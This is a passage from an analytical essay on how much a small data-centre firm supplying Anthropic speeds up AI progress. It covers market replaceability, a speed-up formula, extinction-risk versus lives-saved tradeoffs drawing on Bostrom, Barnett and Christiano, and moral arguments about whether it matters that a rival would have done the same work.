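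| Scarcest input | Supply elasticity of sites | Supply elasticity of chips | Net share | Net addition from 121 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 0.1 | 1 | 67% | 81 megawatts |
| Both equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30% | 37 megawatts |
| Chips | 1 | 0.1 | 4% | 5 megawatts |

A founder can therefore infer very little about their company's net addition from the scarcity of compute alone, because that addition is sixteen times larger in the top row than in the bottom one. The evidence on inputs suggests a value between the first two rows for capacity that opens in several years, and one at or below the middle row for capacity that needs chips now, as Volta's does.

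All three figures are based on the assumption that nobody else would have used the founder's site. This is doubtful in Volta's case, because Bitdeer had strong reason to rent the Tydal campus to someone else if Volta had not taken it.

### Earlier capacity and extra capacity

If another tenant would have come to Tydal eventually, Volta's chips raise total capacity only until that rival would have caught up, rather than for as long as they run. Some of the effect can last longer, because the developer keeps the revenue it earned and the results of the experiments it ran in the meantime.

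The Nscale campus shows how quickly a good site can find a new tenant. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for it in March 2026 but pulled out that summer. By 26 August, Anthropic had agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts there. The building was not going to have chips until late 2027 anyway, so the change of tenant may have caused no delay.

Tydal is smaller and was much closer to completion, so it would have been easier to lease. But a new tenant would have needed a customer, a chip order and bank guarantees, which took Volta's founders about half a year to assemble. Epoch AI also argues that Anthropic can build faster by working with several developers at once, since each has its own sites and construction crews. An additional competent firm can make capacity available sooner even if others could have done the same work.

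Volta's contract covers 726 megawatt-years. To combine these possibilities, suppose there was an 80% chance that another tenant would have filled Tydal six months later and a 20% chance that nobody would have used it during those six years. Without Volta, about 194 megawatt-years of the site's capacity would then have gone unused on average (80% of 60 plus 20% of 726). But the chips would mostly have gone to other sites while Tydal stood empty. If sites and chips were equally scarce, only 30% of that capacity would be a net addition, or about 58 megawatt-years, which is 8% of the contract. The net addition would be about 18% of the contract if only sites were scarce, and about 1% if only chips were.

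The 20% chance that no rival would have come contributes three-quarters of the total. Apart from the scarcity of chips, nothing else in this calculation matters as much. A founder who wants to know the firm's real effect should therefore spend more time estimating that chance than working out who the most likely rival is.

### How interchangeable are the suppliers?

Anthropic had other potential suppliers. In July 2026, a few weeks before the Volta contract became public, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) described talks over a lease of the same size. Six days after the Volta news, Macquarie (2026) announced that it and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would set up a company called Theseus Infrastructure to build data centres for Anthropic. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026) reports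 that AMD, a rival to Nvidia, had already agreed to supply up to 2 gigawatts of chips. In one month that autumn, according to Sina Finance's *Anthropic 新增约 100 亿美元微软、谷歌云算力采* (2026), Anthropic promised two existing suppliers, Microsoft and Google, about $10 billion more for cloud servers through 2033, which matched the value of the whole Volta contract.

Prices suggest the same thing. Nscale's contract works out at about $16 million per megawatt per year, and Volta's at about $14 million if all of it runs at Tydal. Both firms will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the customer seems to pay a broadly similar price for them in Norway and West Virginia.

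But a supplier who signs a contract doesn't always deliver. In August 2026 Lambda, an American rental firm backed by Nvidia, agreed to supply Anthropic with compute worth $34.9 billion, as part of a $41.3 billion commitment. Either side could leave if Lambda had not secured the lease on its data centre by a certain date. Lambda missed the deadline, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's filing of 10 November. (Sina Finance says the problem was construction, but Cape Fear Advisors' account of the previous filing also mentions the lease.) Neither side had given notice, and Anthropic told investors it had no present intention of doing so.

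Anthropic may be waiting because it has no better option, which would mean suppliers are harder to replace than the long list of deals implies. It seems at least as likely that Anthropic loses nothing by waiting, since it can keep the right to cancel while it orders more from Microsoft and Google.

Lambda's trouble also shows that a rental firm can be replaceable even when its site is not. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reports that Hut 8 is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas. According to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026), the lease reportedly belonged to Nvidia. If so, the companies with the building, the lease and the chips would remain if Lambda dropped out, and they could look for another operator.

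Nscale's contract is uncertain for a different reason. Cape Fear Advisors note that it obliges Nscale only to make its "best efforts" to raise the money, and ServerNews has reported that Nvidia was discussing credit guarantees for the deal. Nscale had booked roughly $100 million of revenue in a recent quarter, so it could hardly pay for a campus of this size by itself. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's total commitments, about $213.8 billion of $895.4 billion, depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or fall under a cancellation right that already applies. Almost all of that amount falls due after September 2027, so the least certain commitments are mostly for later capacity.

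If suppliers often fail, a founder has to compare the new firm's reliability with the rival's. Suppose Volta has a 90% chance of delivering on time and the firm that Anthropic would otherwise have chosen has a 60% chance. Choosing Volta then adds 30% of the contract's capacity on average, before any effect on the chip market, even though another company was ready to sign. An excellent operator therefore can't assume its work makes no difference just because a rival would have taken the contract, since the rival might have done it badly. But a firm less than a year old may be less reliable than the one it displaces, in which case its founders have slowed their customer down.

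### The expected shake-out

Many rental firms, or neoclouds, may not survive as independent companies. *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (クラウド Watch, October 2026) reported a forecast that more than 80% of them will struggle to stay independent, despite strong demand for their chips, because they depend on debt to expand. In the same month, Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds, of which he counted more than 200, in a post that Cape Fear Advisors quote. He also wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial income outside AI data centres. Musk competes with these firms, because his company SpaceX rents Colossus capacity to Anthropic under agreements that Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus.

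A founder who has already secured funding would add more capacity, on net, in a shake-out. If lenders turn away most new firms, fewer rivals can build in the founder's place, and a site like Tydal is more likely to stay empty, or to stay empty until a hyperscaler takes it. The same founder would have added much less in early 2026, when investors would finance almost anyone with a contract from a frontier developer.

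Bankruptcy would not remove much compute that already exists. When a rental firm goes bankrupt, its creditors sell the chips or bring in another operator to run them, and they have good reason to act quickly because the chips lose value each month. The previous glut suggests how far prices could fall. Conrad saw owners who had built clusters without customers sell time on Nvidia H100s for 40 cents an hour, according to Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble, GPU Offtake*, a summary of a podcast with him. The founders of those clusters lost money, but AI developers still benefited from the added supply. A founder who worries about AI risk should not count on business failure to undo the firm's effect. Failure could make things worse, since the next owner may not share the founder's views about which customers to serve.

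### Marketplaces

SF Compute, a marketplace for spare chip time, began as a two-person start-up that wanted to train audio models. It signed a year-long lease on a cluster but needed it for only a month, so it had to find users for the other eleven months or go out of business. The order book it built to do this now lets customers resell their time for a small fee on each transaction, according to *The San Francisco Compute Company*, a page by its investor DCVC.

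Suppose customers leave a 100-megawatt cluster idle for a fifth of the time, and a marketplace finds users for half of those hours. That is equivalent to 10 megawatts of new capacity. Nobody had to outbid another buyer for chips, so the first formula applies. Over a few months, with *s* at 0.1 and *d* at 1, the net addition is about 9 megawatts. Over several years, with *s* at 1, it falls to about 5 because the cheaper hours discourage some new building. A marketplace may therefore add more per megawatt than a firm that orders new chips in a tight market.

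The larger effect may come through finance. SF Compute explains that most rental firms make customers sign long contracts with no way out, and a customer who buys too much can go bankrupt. Customers who can sublet will more readily sign the long contracts that lenders want to see. The company says that subletting "can significantly increase the levered returns for cluster owners", meaning the profit on their own money after they pay for the loans. SF Compute gives no figures for this sales claim, but the reasoning is sound. Subletting would matter most to universities and small companies, because a bank could count on someone else to take over the lease.

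In addition to running its marketplace, SF Compute now builds and operates clusters that outside investors own. Conrad compares this to Marriott managing hotels that belong to other people. He says sovereign wealth funds and infrastructure funds can provide cheaper capital than venture firms, which lets SF Compute charge less. SF Compute has to find sites and chips for these clusters like any other rental firm, so the net capacity they add depends on the same scarce inputs as Volta's.

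Resold hours also don't necessarily go to small customers. Frontier developers buy short-term compute when they run out of their own. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, although it cost significantly more than the company's long-term supply. A marketplace that excluded frontier developers would have to turn down some of its best-paying customers.

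### Imitators

A successful founder may also show others that the business works. Epoch AI describes this happening with Anthropic's chip loans. The first deals establish standard contracts, market prices and a group of investors who understand the risks, so later deals become larger and cheaper. Broadcom and the lenders Apollo and Blackstone present their $35 billion financing as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

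Volta could play a similar role for small firms, since anyone with contacts in land and finance could try to copy it. If each firm, including the imitators, led others to build half as much capacity as it built itself, the total would be twice the original firm's capacity, and a founder who counted only the firm's own capacity would miss half of the effect.

Volta's multiplier is probably much closer to one. CoreWeave and the bitcoin miners had shown years earlier that a small company could borrow against an AI customer's promise to pay, and by Musk's count more than 200 firms were already trying. Imitators also need chips and powered sites, and if those stay scarce, the newcomers mostly take them from one another. The firms that pioneer a new way to finance compute therefore bear more responsibility than the firms that copy them. Investors also learn from failures, so a new firm that defaults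 on its first large contract could make it harder for the next founder to borrow.

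## How should a small speed-up be weighed?

A founder's net addition to compute is measured in megawatts, but people who worry about AI risk care about how much sooner advanced AI arrives. Converting megawatts into days takes a short formula with several uncertain inputs. Deciding how much those days matter is harder, because people disagree about whose lives to count and whether a delay would make AI any safer.

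### From megawatts to days

If a developer's compute doubles every year, it grows by 1% in about five days. A supplier who gives this developer 1% more compute than it would otherwise have had therefore puts it about five days ahead. As long as its compute stays 1% higher, the developer reaches every later level about five days early.

The general formula uses logarithms because compute grows exponentially. Let *G* be the factor by which the developer's compute grows in a year (2 in the example), and let *x* be the extra compute as a share of what the developer already has (0.01). The extra compute puts the developer ln(1 + *x*)/ln *G* years ahead, where ln is the natural logarithm.

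Two corrections reduce this. Progress also comes from better training methods, so if compute accounts for a share *c* of progress, the extra chips bring new capabilities forward by only *c* times as many days. And if only a fraction *n* of the capacity is a net addition, only that fraction counts. Together:

speed-up in years = *n* × *c* × ln(1 + *x*)/ln *G*

The inputs for Volta's site at Tydal come from a projection that Parekh takes from the newsletter measuredai. Anthropic, Volta's reported customer, would grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027, so *G* is 1.9. Tydal's 133 megawatts are 1.4% of 9.5 gigawatts. The speed-up is therefore 0.022 years, or about 8 days, before the two corrections.

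The answer depends slightly on the date and on whether one counts the power a site draws or the power that reaches its computers. At Tydal, 121 of the 133 megawatts reach the computers. Some sites lose much more to overheads. A campus in Louisiana that will serve Anthropic, for example, draws 330 megawatts to deliver 245.

| Date and way of counting | Tydal's share of Anthropic's compute | Speed-up before corrections |
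|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, all power | 1.4% | 7.9 days |
| End of 2027, power for computers only, if the 9.5 gigawatts also leave out overheads | 1.3% | 7.2 days |
| End of 2027, power for computers only, if the 9.5 gigawatts include overheads as large as Louisiana's | 1.7% | 9.7 days |
| End of March 2027, all power | 2.3% | 12.7 days |
| End of 2028, all power | 0.9% | 7.1 days |

The speed-up is largest in March 2027, when the second half of Tydal is due to open. Anthropic would then have about 5.9 gigawatts if it grew steadily. It expects more than 15 gigawatts by the end of 2028, so Tydal's share would be much smaller. But the speed-up hardly falls after 2027 because Anthropic's growth also slows, and a developer growing 1.6-fold a year takes longer to add the same percentage than one growing 1.9-fold.

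Older studies credited compute with about 60% of progress, which makes *c* 0.6. The simple market formulas give an *n* of between 0.09, for a founder who bids for chips in a tight market, and 0.5, once suppliers have had several years to adjust. With those values, the speed-up falls from 7.9 days to between 0.4 and 2.4 days. For Tydal, the estimate that 8% of the contract is a net addition, which allows for the chance of another tenant, also gives about 0.4 days. The speed-up would be about 20 hours if only sites were scarce, and about one hour if only chips were scarce.

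These figures could be too low if better methods depend on large clusters, as the newer evidence suggests. With *c* at 1, the range becomes 0.7 to 4 days. The figures could be too high if the net addition is temporary, because most of the developer's lead then ends once a rival would have caught up. The formula also assumes that the developer divides the new compute between research and customers as it divides the rest.

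### From one developer to the frontier

A given level of AI arrives when the first developer reaches it, so speeding up Anthropic by 0.4 to 2.4 days changes that date only if Anthropic would have got there first. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected speed-up for the frontier is a third as large, or 3 to 19 hours.

If all frontier developers together had 30 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2027 (an illustrative total) and grew at Anthropic's rate, Tydal's share would be 0.4%, and the corrected speed-up would again be between 3 and 18 hours.

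Other effects increase the overall speed-up. Some of Volta's chips would otherwise have gone to buyers whose work doesn't advance the frontier, so moving them to Anthropic speeds up progress even though the total number of chips hasn't changed. Anthropic's rivals also learn from its results, and a rival that falls behind may spend more to catch up. Nobody has good numbers for any of these effects, so a founder should probably treat the customer's own speed-up as near the top of the plausible range and a third of it as a reasonable middle estimate.

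A dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, offers a rough check. Critics thought Christiano's work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made ChatGPT possible and so drawn a lot of money into AI. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argued that other people would have developed RLHF before long, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have produced a similar chatbot.

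One critic replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT alone had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic and Christiano had different totals for AI investment in mind. Once the critic put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that an increase in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week.

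The formula gives a speed-up of 7 to 17 days for 2–5% more compute, with *G* at 1.9, *c* at 0.6 and no reduction for replaceability. The close match with Christiano's estimate is partly luck, since he was considering different years and money that also pays for staff. Still, two methods that share almost no inputs both suggest that a few per cent more resources gives a speed-up of days or weeks rather than months.

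### Lives on both sides

Suppose that delaying frontier AI by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. (This figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the true one.) A speed-up of 0.4 days would then add about 1 in 90,000 to the risk, and a speed-up of 2.4 days would add about 1 in 15,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 in 90,000 chance of everyone dying amounts to about 90,000 expected deaths.

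Developing advanced AI sooner might also save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a speed-up of 0.4 days would save 68,000 people.

On these assumptions, the founder's decision could cause a net loss of 22,000 lives, but quite modest changes to them would turn that into a net gain. Either way, the result is very large for one company that causes a speed-up of 0.4 days. A founder therefore can't dismiss either the harms or the benefits as trivial just because the speed-up is short.

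About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of everyone alive. If AI would end death, a year's delay would save more people than die because of it only if it cut extinction risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. The threshold is lower if AI would do less good.

| What earlier AI would achieve | Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
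|---|---|---|
| Prevents all deaths | People alive now | 0.76 percentage points |
| Prevents half of all deaths | People alive now | 0.38 points |
| Postpones all deaths by 10 years, where extinction would cost each person 40 | People alive now | 0.19 points |
| Prevents a tenth of all deaths | People alive now | 0.08 points |
| Any of these | All future generations as well | less than 0.0000001 points |

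Someone who thinks a year's delay would cut the risk by one point should oppose a speed-up in every row. If they think it would cut the risk by half a point, they should support a speed-up in the top row, and if a tenth of a point, in the top three rows. In the last row, which comes from an older argument of Bostrom's, almost any reduction in risk would justify delay.

Slow drug approval doesn't by itself cancel the benefit of discovering a drug sooner. In a reply to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), Charlie Guthmann notes that a new medicine takes at least seven years to win approval even if an AI invents it in an instant. If those seven years start whenever AI discovers the drug, discovering it a day earlier still gets it to patients a day earlier. But a day's speed-up in AI would save hardly anyone if something else determines when patients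 get the drug, such as a shortage of laboratories or a health system that can't pay.

### Whose future counts?

The last row of the table comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters much more than hurrying. He calculated that if humanity could settle our local supercluster of galaxies, each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his most cautious estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving a few years late wastes a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

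This holds for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, whoever lives them. It doesn't hold on a person-affecting view, on which people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who holds this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits came.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs the benefits of launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, against the risk that it kills everyone. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky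 heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

Few people think the choice is between now and never, so he also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most of his cases, the answer is no more than a few years. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it goes very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, and if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Caring less about the distant future mostly favours waiting longer, while giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours launching sooner.

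The part of Bostrom's analysis most relevant to a compute founder divides time into the years before developers have superintelligence and the period when they have it but haven't released it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the real system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause before releasing it. In many of his scenarios, speeding up the first stage is best.

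A founder who adds compute now shortens the stage where, in this model, delay is least valuable. But the same compute could make the later pause harder to keep. Anthropic must pay its largest cloud suppliers whether or not it uses their chips, and each additional long-term contract adds to what it would owe during a pause. A developer with such contracts could keep selling older models, and its researchers would want a lot of compute for testing, but it would still be under more pressure to release the new system than a developer that owed less.

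Bostrom's model also overstates how many deaths a short delay would cause. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. But most of the world's people are fairly young, and far fewer die each year, about 1 in 130 by his own daily figure. A year's delay would therefore cause about a third as many deaths as the model implies, though the gap narrows over several decades as today's population ages. The lower rate is the right one for a founder weighing hours or days.

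Bostrom doesn't present this as his overall verdict. He explains in the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a second analysis, focused on reducing the risk to humanity's whole future, but set it aside because the text was already long. In a comment on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so at least some of the older people an early launch is supposed to help would rather wait.

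The break-even point has a disturbing result when used as a rule for many decisions. If people accepted 0.76 percentage points of extra extinction risk for each year they brought AI forward, bringing it forward by a century would push the chance of extinction past 50%. On a person-affecting view this is a fair trade, because nearly everyone alive today would otherwise die during that century. Anyone who finds it unacceptable probably cares about future generations more than the view allows.

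### The case for going faster

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, reaches a conclusion closer to Marc Andreessen's, but he would accept some delays. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (Bostrom's daily figure gives about 620 million.) These examples work out to 10 points and 0.1 points per year of delay, on either side of the 0.76-point break-even. Barnett supports acceleration because he thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that waiting would do little to prevent it, which would put the true figure close to zero.

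Barnett also disputes Bostrom's 2003 argument. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would survive and could build their own civilisation. On this view, extinction by AI would be a terrible loss for eight billion people but would not leave the universe empty, so the comparison is between the number of deaths on each side.

David Denkenberger replied to Barnett that this argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. So many future lives are at stake that even a tiny difference in value would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone it, in which case humans would gain a short period of control without changing the long-run future. Denkenberger thinks humans will probably lose control eventually. But Barnett's answer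 requires near-certainty, because even a small chance of keeping control permanently would make the stakes enormous again.

Denkenberger's argument is stronger than Barnett's for anyone who gives future people full weight, but Barnett's doubts about predicting the far future still apply. A founder may reasonably believe that extinction would be astronomically bad without being able to tell whether a 0.4-day speed-up makes it more or less likely.

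Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that AI might not survive us. If people used it to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could run their own power stations, the world would be left as empty as after an asteroid strike.

Some people take the risks of AI seriously but still want it sooner. *You Better Mechanize* describes Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, as someone who cares about safety, worries most about a few people gaining too much power, and has strong reasons to want AI sooner. Someone with those worries may care more about who controls the compute than about when AI arrives. A small rental firm does little to spread power if it sells to the largest developers, but it might help if it serves universities and start-ups.

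*You Better Mechanize* is mainly about Mechanize, the start-up that Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded to help automate work. Besiroglu and Erdil argued in 2025 that superintelligence would not come before about 2045, which would leave plenty of time to learn from practical uses of AI. If superintelligence is close, as the essay holds, Mechanize's work leaves less time to prepare. The essay sharply criticises the company, but its author no longer worries about the effect of more money going into AI and cares more about which abilities developers work on. By that standard, a founder who supplies general-purpose compute does less harm than one who collects training data for AI agents, although the compute may help train those agents too.

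### Could more compute now make AI safer?

Some people think a speed-up could be good for safety, contrary to what has been assumed so far. They argue that slowing down may build up a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could let AI capability jump suddenly once developers use it. If governments halted AI training but chipmakers kept producing chips, the first developer to resume could train a far larger model than anyone had experience with. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire.

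Christiano similarly argued that if developers hold back on spending now, they can scale up faster later. He would rather the first AI able to transform the economy cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since developers who already spend heavily have less room for a sudden increase. He also expects most useful safety research to happen close to the time dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study real examples of deception and cheating.

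Suppose that advancing today's AI by a year would bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because chip production and training new researchers still take time. Safety efforts would lose a year now but gain half a year shortbefore dangerous AI arrives, and these would cancel out if a year in that later period is worth twice as much for safety as a year now. Christiano thought that effects like these offset most of the benefit of slower progress, which is a weaker claim than that faster progress is good.

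But a founder who orders more chips adds to the stock of them. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that building advanced AI soon was safer, partly because there was less compute overhang. In 2024, he reportedly sought as much as $7 trillion for chip factories. Critics objected that if the limited number of chips keeps AI progress gradual, making far more of them removes that restraint.

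Altman's defenders answered that developers would put each new chip to work at once, so problems would appear gradually and researchers would have time to respond. They had a point about idle chips, but developers can also switch chips from answering customers' questions to running research. OpenAI's hundredfold shift towards coding models shows how quickly a developer can reassign its machines. A large fleet serving customers is therefore close to being an overhang, even though every chip is busy.

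The argument works better for a marketplace like SF Compute, which fills idle hours, than for Volta, which orders new chips. Manufacturers expand capacity to meet part of Volta's order, so there will be more chips in every later year. The 2026 market is so tight that there is little idle compute to use up, so the argument gives little support even to a marketplace.

One could argue, more speculatively, that the build-out slows dangerous AI by wasting money. Some researchers believe that language models will never lead to human-level AI. If they are right, the companies training them are spending a generation's talent and capital on an approach that will fail, and when the boom collapses, investors may avoid all AI research for years. Blocking data centres could then backfire by pushing developers towards a more dangerous approach while they still have money to pursue it.

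Even people who find this argument plausible tend to distrust it. The boom has drawn so much money into AI that rival approaches may be getting more funding than they would have without it. Most of those approaches would run on the same chips, so they would benefit if a crash made chips cheap. Language models could also help researchers sooner find the approach that replaces them.

To justify founding a firm on these grounds, someone would have to be very confident that language models are a dead end. Suppose each dollar spent on compute does one unit of good by diverting money if language models are a dead end, and one unit of harm otherwise. The good outweighs the harm only if the chance of a dead end is above 50%. If diversion does a tenth as much good, the chance has to be above about 91%. Recent progress makes either figure hard to defend.

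### Will anyone use the extra time?

One of Altman's critics imagined everyone on Earth going to sleep for 20 years and then resuming work. AI would arrive 20 years later but just as abruptly, and the world would be no safer because nobody would have done any work during the delay.

If a founder decides not to build, the 0.4-day delay gives people extra time to work, but nobody will know about it. Governments therefore can't plan around it as they could around a six-month pause that developers announced in advance. The benefit is whatever safety researchers, regulators and everyone else would do in an ordinary ten hours.

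Those hours may also be lost at a less valuable time. If Volta's compute brings every later model forward by the same 0.4 days, researchers still have as long to study each generation. They lose the 0.4 days around 2027, when the compute arrives. On Christiano's view, that time is worth less than time close to dangerous AI, but the difference is smaller the closer dangerous AI is to 2027.

Barnett doubts that extra time helps. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that AI works the same way. One commenter replied that this is a reason to go slower, since people find it harder to learn from a technology that changes quickly. Learning from accidents also works only if people survive them. It has probably helped with current models, which follow instructions better than their predecessors, but it offers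 little protection against a first failure that nobody can reverse.

The founder therefore needs to estimate how much ordinary safety work reduces the risk. If a year of it reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a full point, a 0.4-day speed-up adds about 1 in 900,000 to the risk of extinction, or 9,000 expected deaths. The speed-up would then be expected to save more people alive today than it killed if AI could prevent more than about an eighth of the world's deaths.

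## Does it matter morally that someone else would have done it?

Allowing for rivals cuts Volta's estimated speed-up from nearly five days to less than half a day. A founder might go further and reason like this:

1. If I don't supply this compute, a rival will supply the same amount.
2. So founding the firm makes no difference to any harm the compute does.
3. An act that makes no difference to a harm isn't wrong on account of that harm.
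4. So I may found the firm.

The claim that a rival would have supplied the compute anyway is about the market, and the evidence suggests it is often roughly true but rarely certain. Even if it were completely true, the rest of the argument would still need a defense.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in Glover, 2003) uses as its main example a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country dropped the research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or a gas-chamber guard could also say that someone else would do the work.

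The founder's conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. At most, the premises show that the harm is no reason against founding the firm, but an act can be wrong for other reasons. A hired killer violates the victim's rights even if the client has a second killer waiting. Whether a compute supplier does anything comparable depends on how far suppliers are responsible for what their customers build.

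### Does the founder really make no difference?

Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that an act that changed nothing would not be wrong. But he thinks people often say their acts change nothing when that isn't true.

People who argue that someone else would have done it sometimes mistake a small difference for none. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person does a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small to notice.

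By this reasoning, a founder who brings dangerous AI ten hours closer can't dismiss the effect just because nobody will feel it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) also calls it a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very many people. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same issue about people whom the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters may have harmed too slightly to notice.

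But the bandit example doesn't answer a founder who expects a rival to build the same capacity. If one bandit stays at home, the village keeps 100 beans because nobody takes his place, whereas the founder claims that another bandit would come and eat them.

Glover's better reply to that claim is to look for side effects. The scientist could do something more useful than weapons research. Refusing openly might also change a few colleagues' minds, and it would leave the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that side effects can favour taking the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and can't find other work. Few compute founders are in that position, since people who can set up a company like Volta within months could build many other things.

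Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. A small party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, so it loses more. Compute firms may work similarly if each new one encourages imitators. Glover concedes that nobody can say where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow, so a founder can't quantify this effect. The possibility of a spiral is still a reason to doubt that the firm makes no difference at all.

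### Ten founders who excuse one another

If there are none of these side effects, the founder's argument depends on whether an act can be wrong because of a harm that would have been just as great without it.

Suppose developers will rent 1,000 megawatts from new firms, and only ten would-be founders could supply it. Each can build up to 250 megawatts. All ten enter the market and build 100 each. Each founder can truthfully say that their firm made no difference to the total, because without it the other nine would have built about 111 each. So on the founder's argument, nobody did wrong by adding to the supply. Yet if all ten had stayed out, nobody would have built any of it.

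Parfit discusses a simpler case in which two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shot made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. All ten founders would have to act differently to prevent the whole 1,000 megawatts, so the group includes all of them.

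Parfit rejects dividing responsibility equally, which would make each founder responsible for 100 megawatts. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, repeats one of Parfit's reasons. In the example, five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each person were credited with saving five lives, the fifth would be right to join in rather than save someone else who will otherwise die. That can't be right, because joining in would save nobody.

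Kagan also doubts that group duties help much. Even if ten founders together ought to stay out, a single founder may still have to decide what to do when the other nine go ahead. He would rather ask how likely one person's choice is to make a difference.

Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. If 67 people buy a chicken one day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away, so no single customer's purchase made a difference. But customers don't usually know the day's total. As far as each can tell, there is a 1 in 25 chance that their purchase adds 25 chickens to the order, which is one chicken on average. He allows an exception for a customer who knows that the total will be 67.

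Each of the ten founders can reason the same way. A founder who stays out reduces the total by 250 megawatts if three or fewer rivals build, and otherwise not at all, because four firms can supply all 1,000 megawatts. Every row of the table except the top one assumes that the rivals decide independently.

| What the founder expects | Chance that staying out matters | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
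| Any number of rivals from none to nine, all equally likely | 40% | 100 megawatts |
| Each rival has a 50% chance of building | 25% | 63 megawatts |
| Each rival has a 70% chance of building | 2.5% | 6 megawatts |
| Each rival has a 90% chance of building | 0.006% | 0.02 megawatts |
| All nine rivals will certainly build | 0% | none |

Kagan's result holds for a founder who knows nothing about the rivals, because the expected effect equals the average effect of 100 megawatts. If the founder has better information, the expected effect can fall to almost nothing.

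Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, makes this objection to Kagan. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that buying one shirt won't lead Richard to print another, even though enough extra sales would. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as expired meat that is made into pet food. For the ten founders, the buffer is the 1,500 megawatts they could build but don't.

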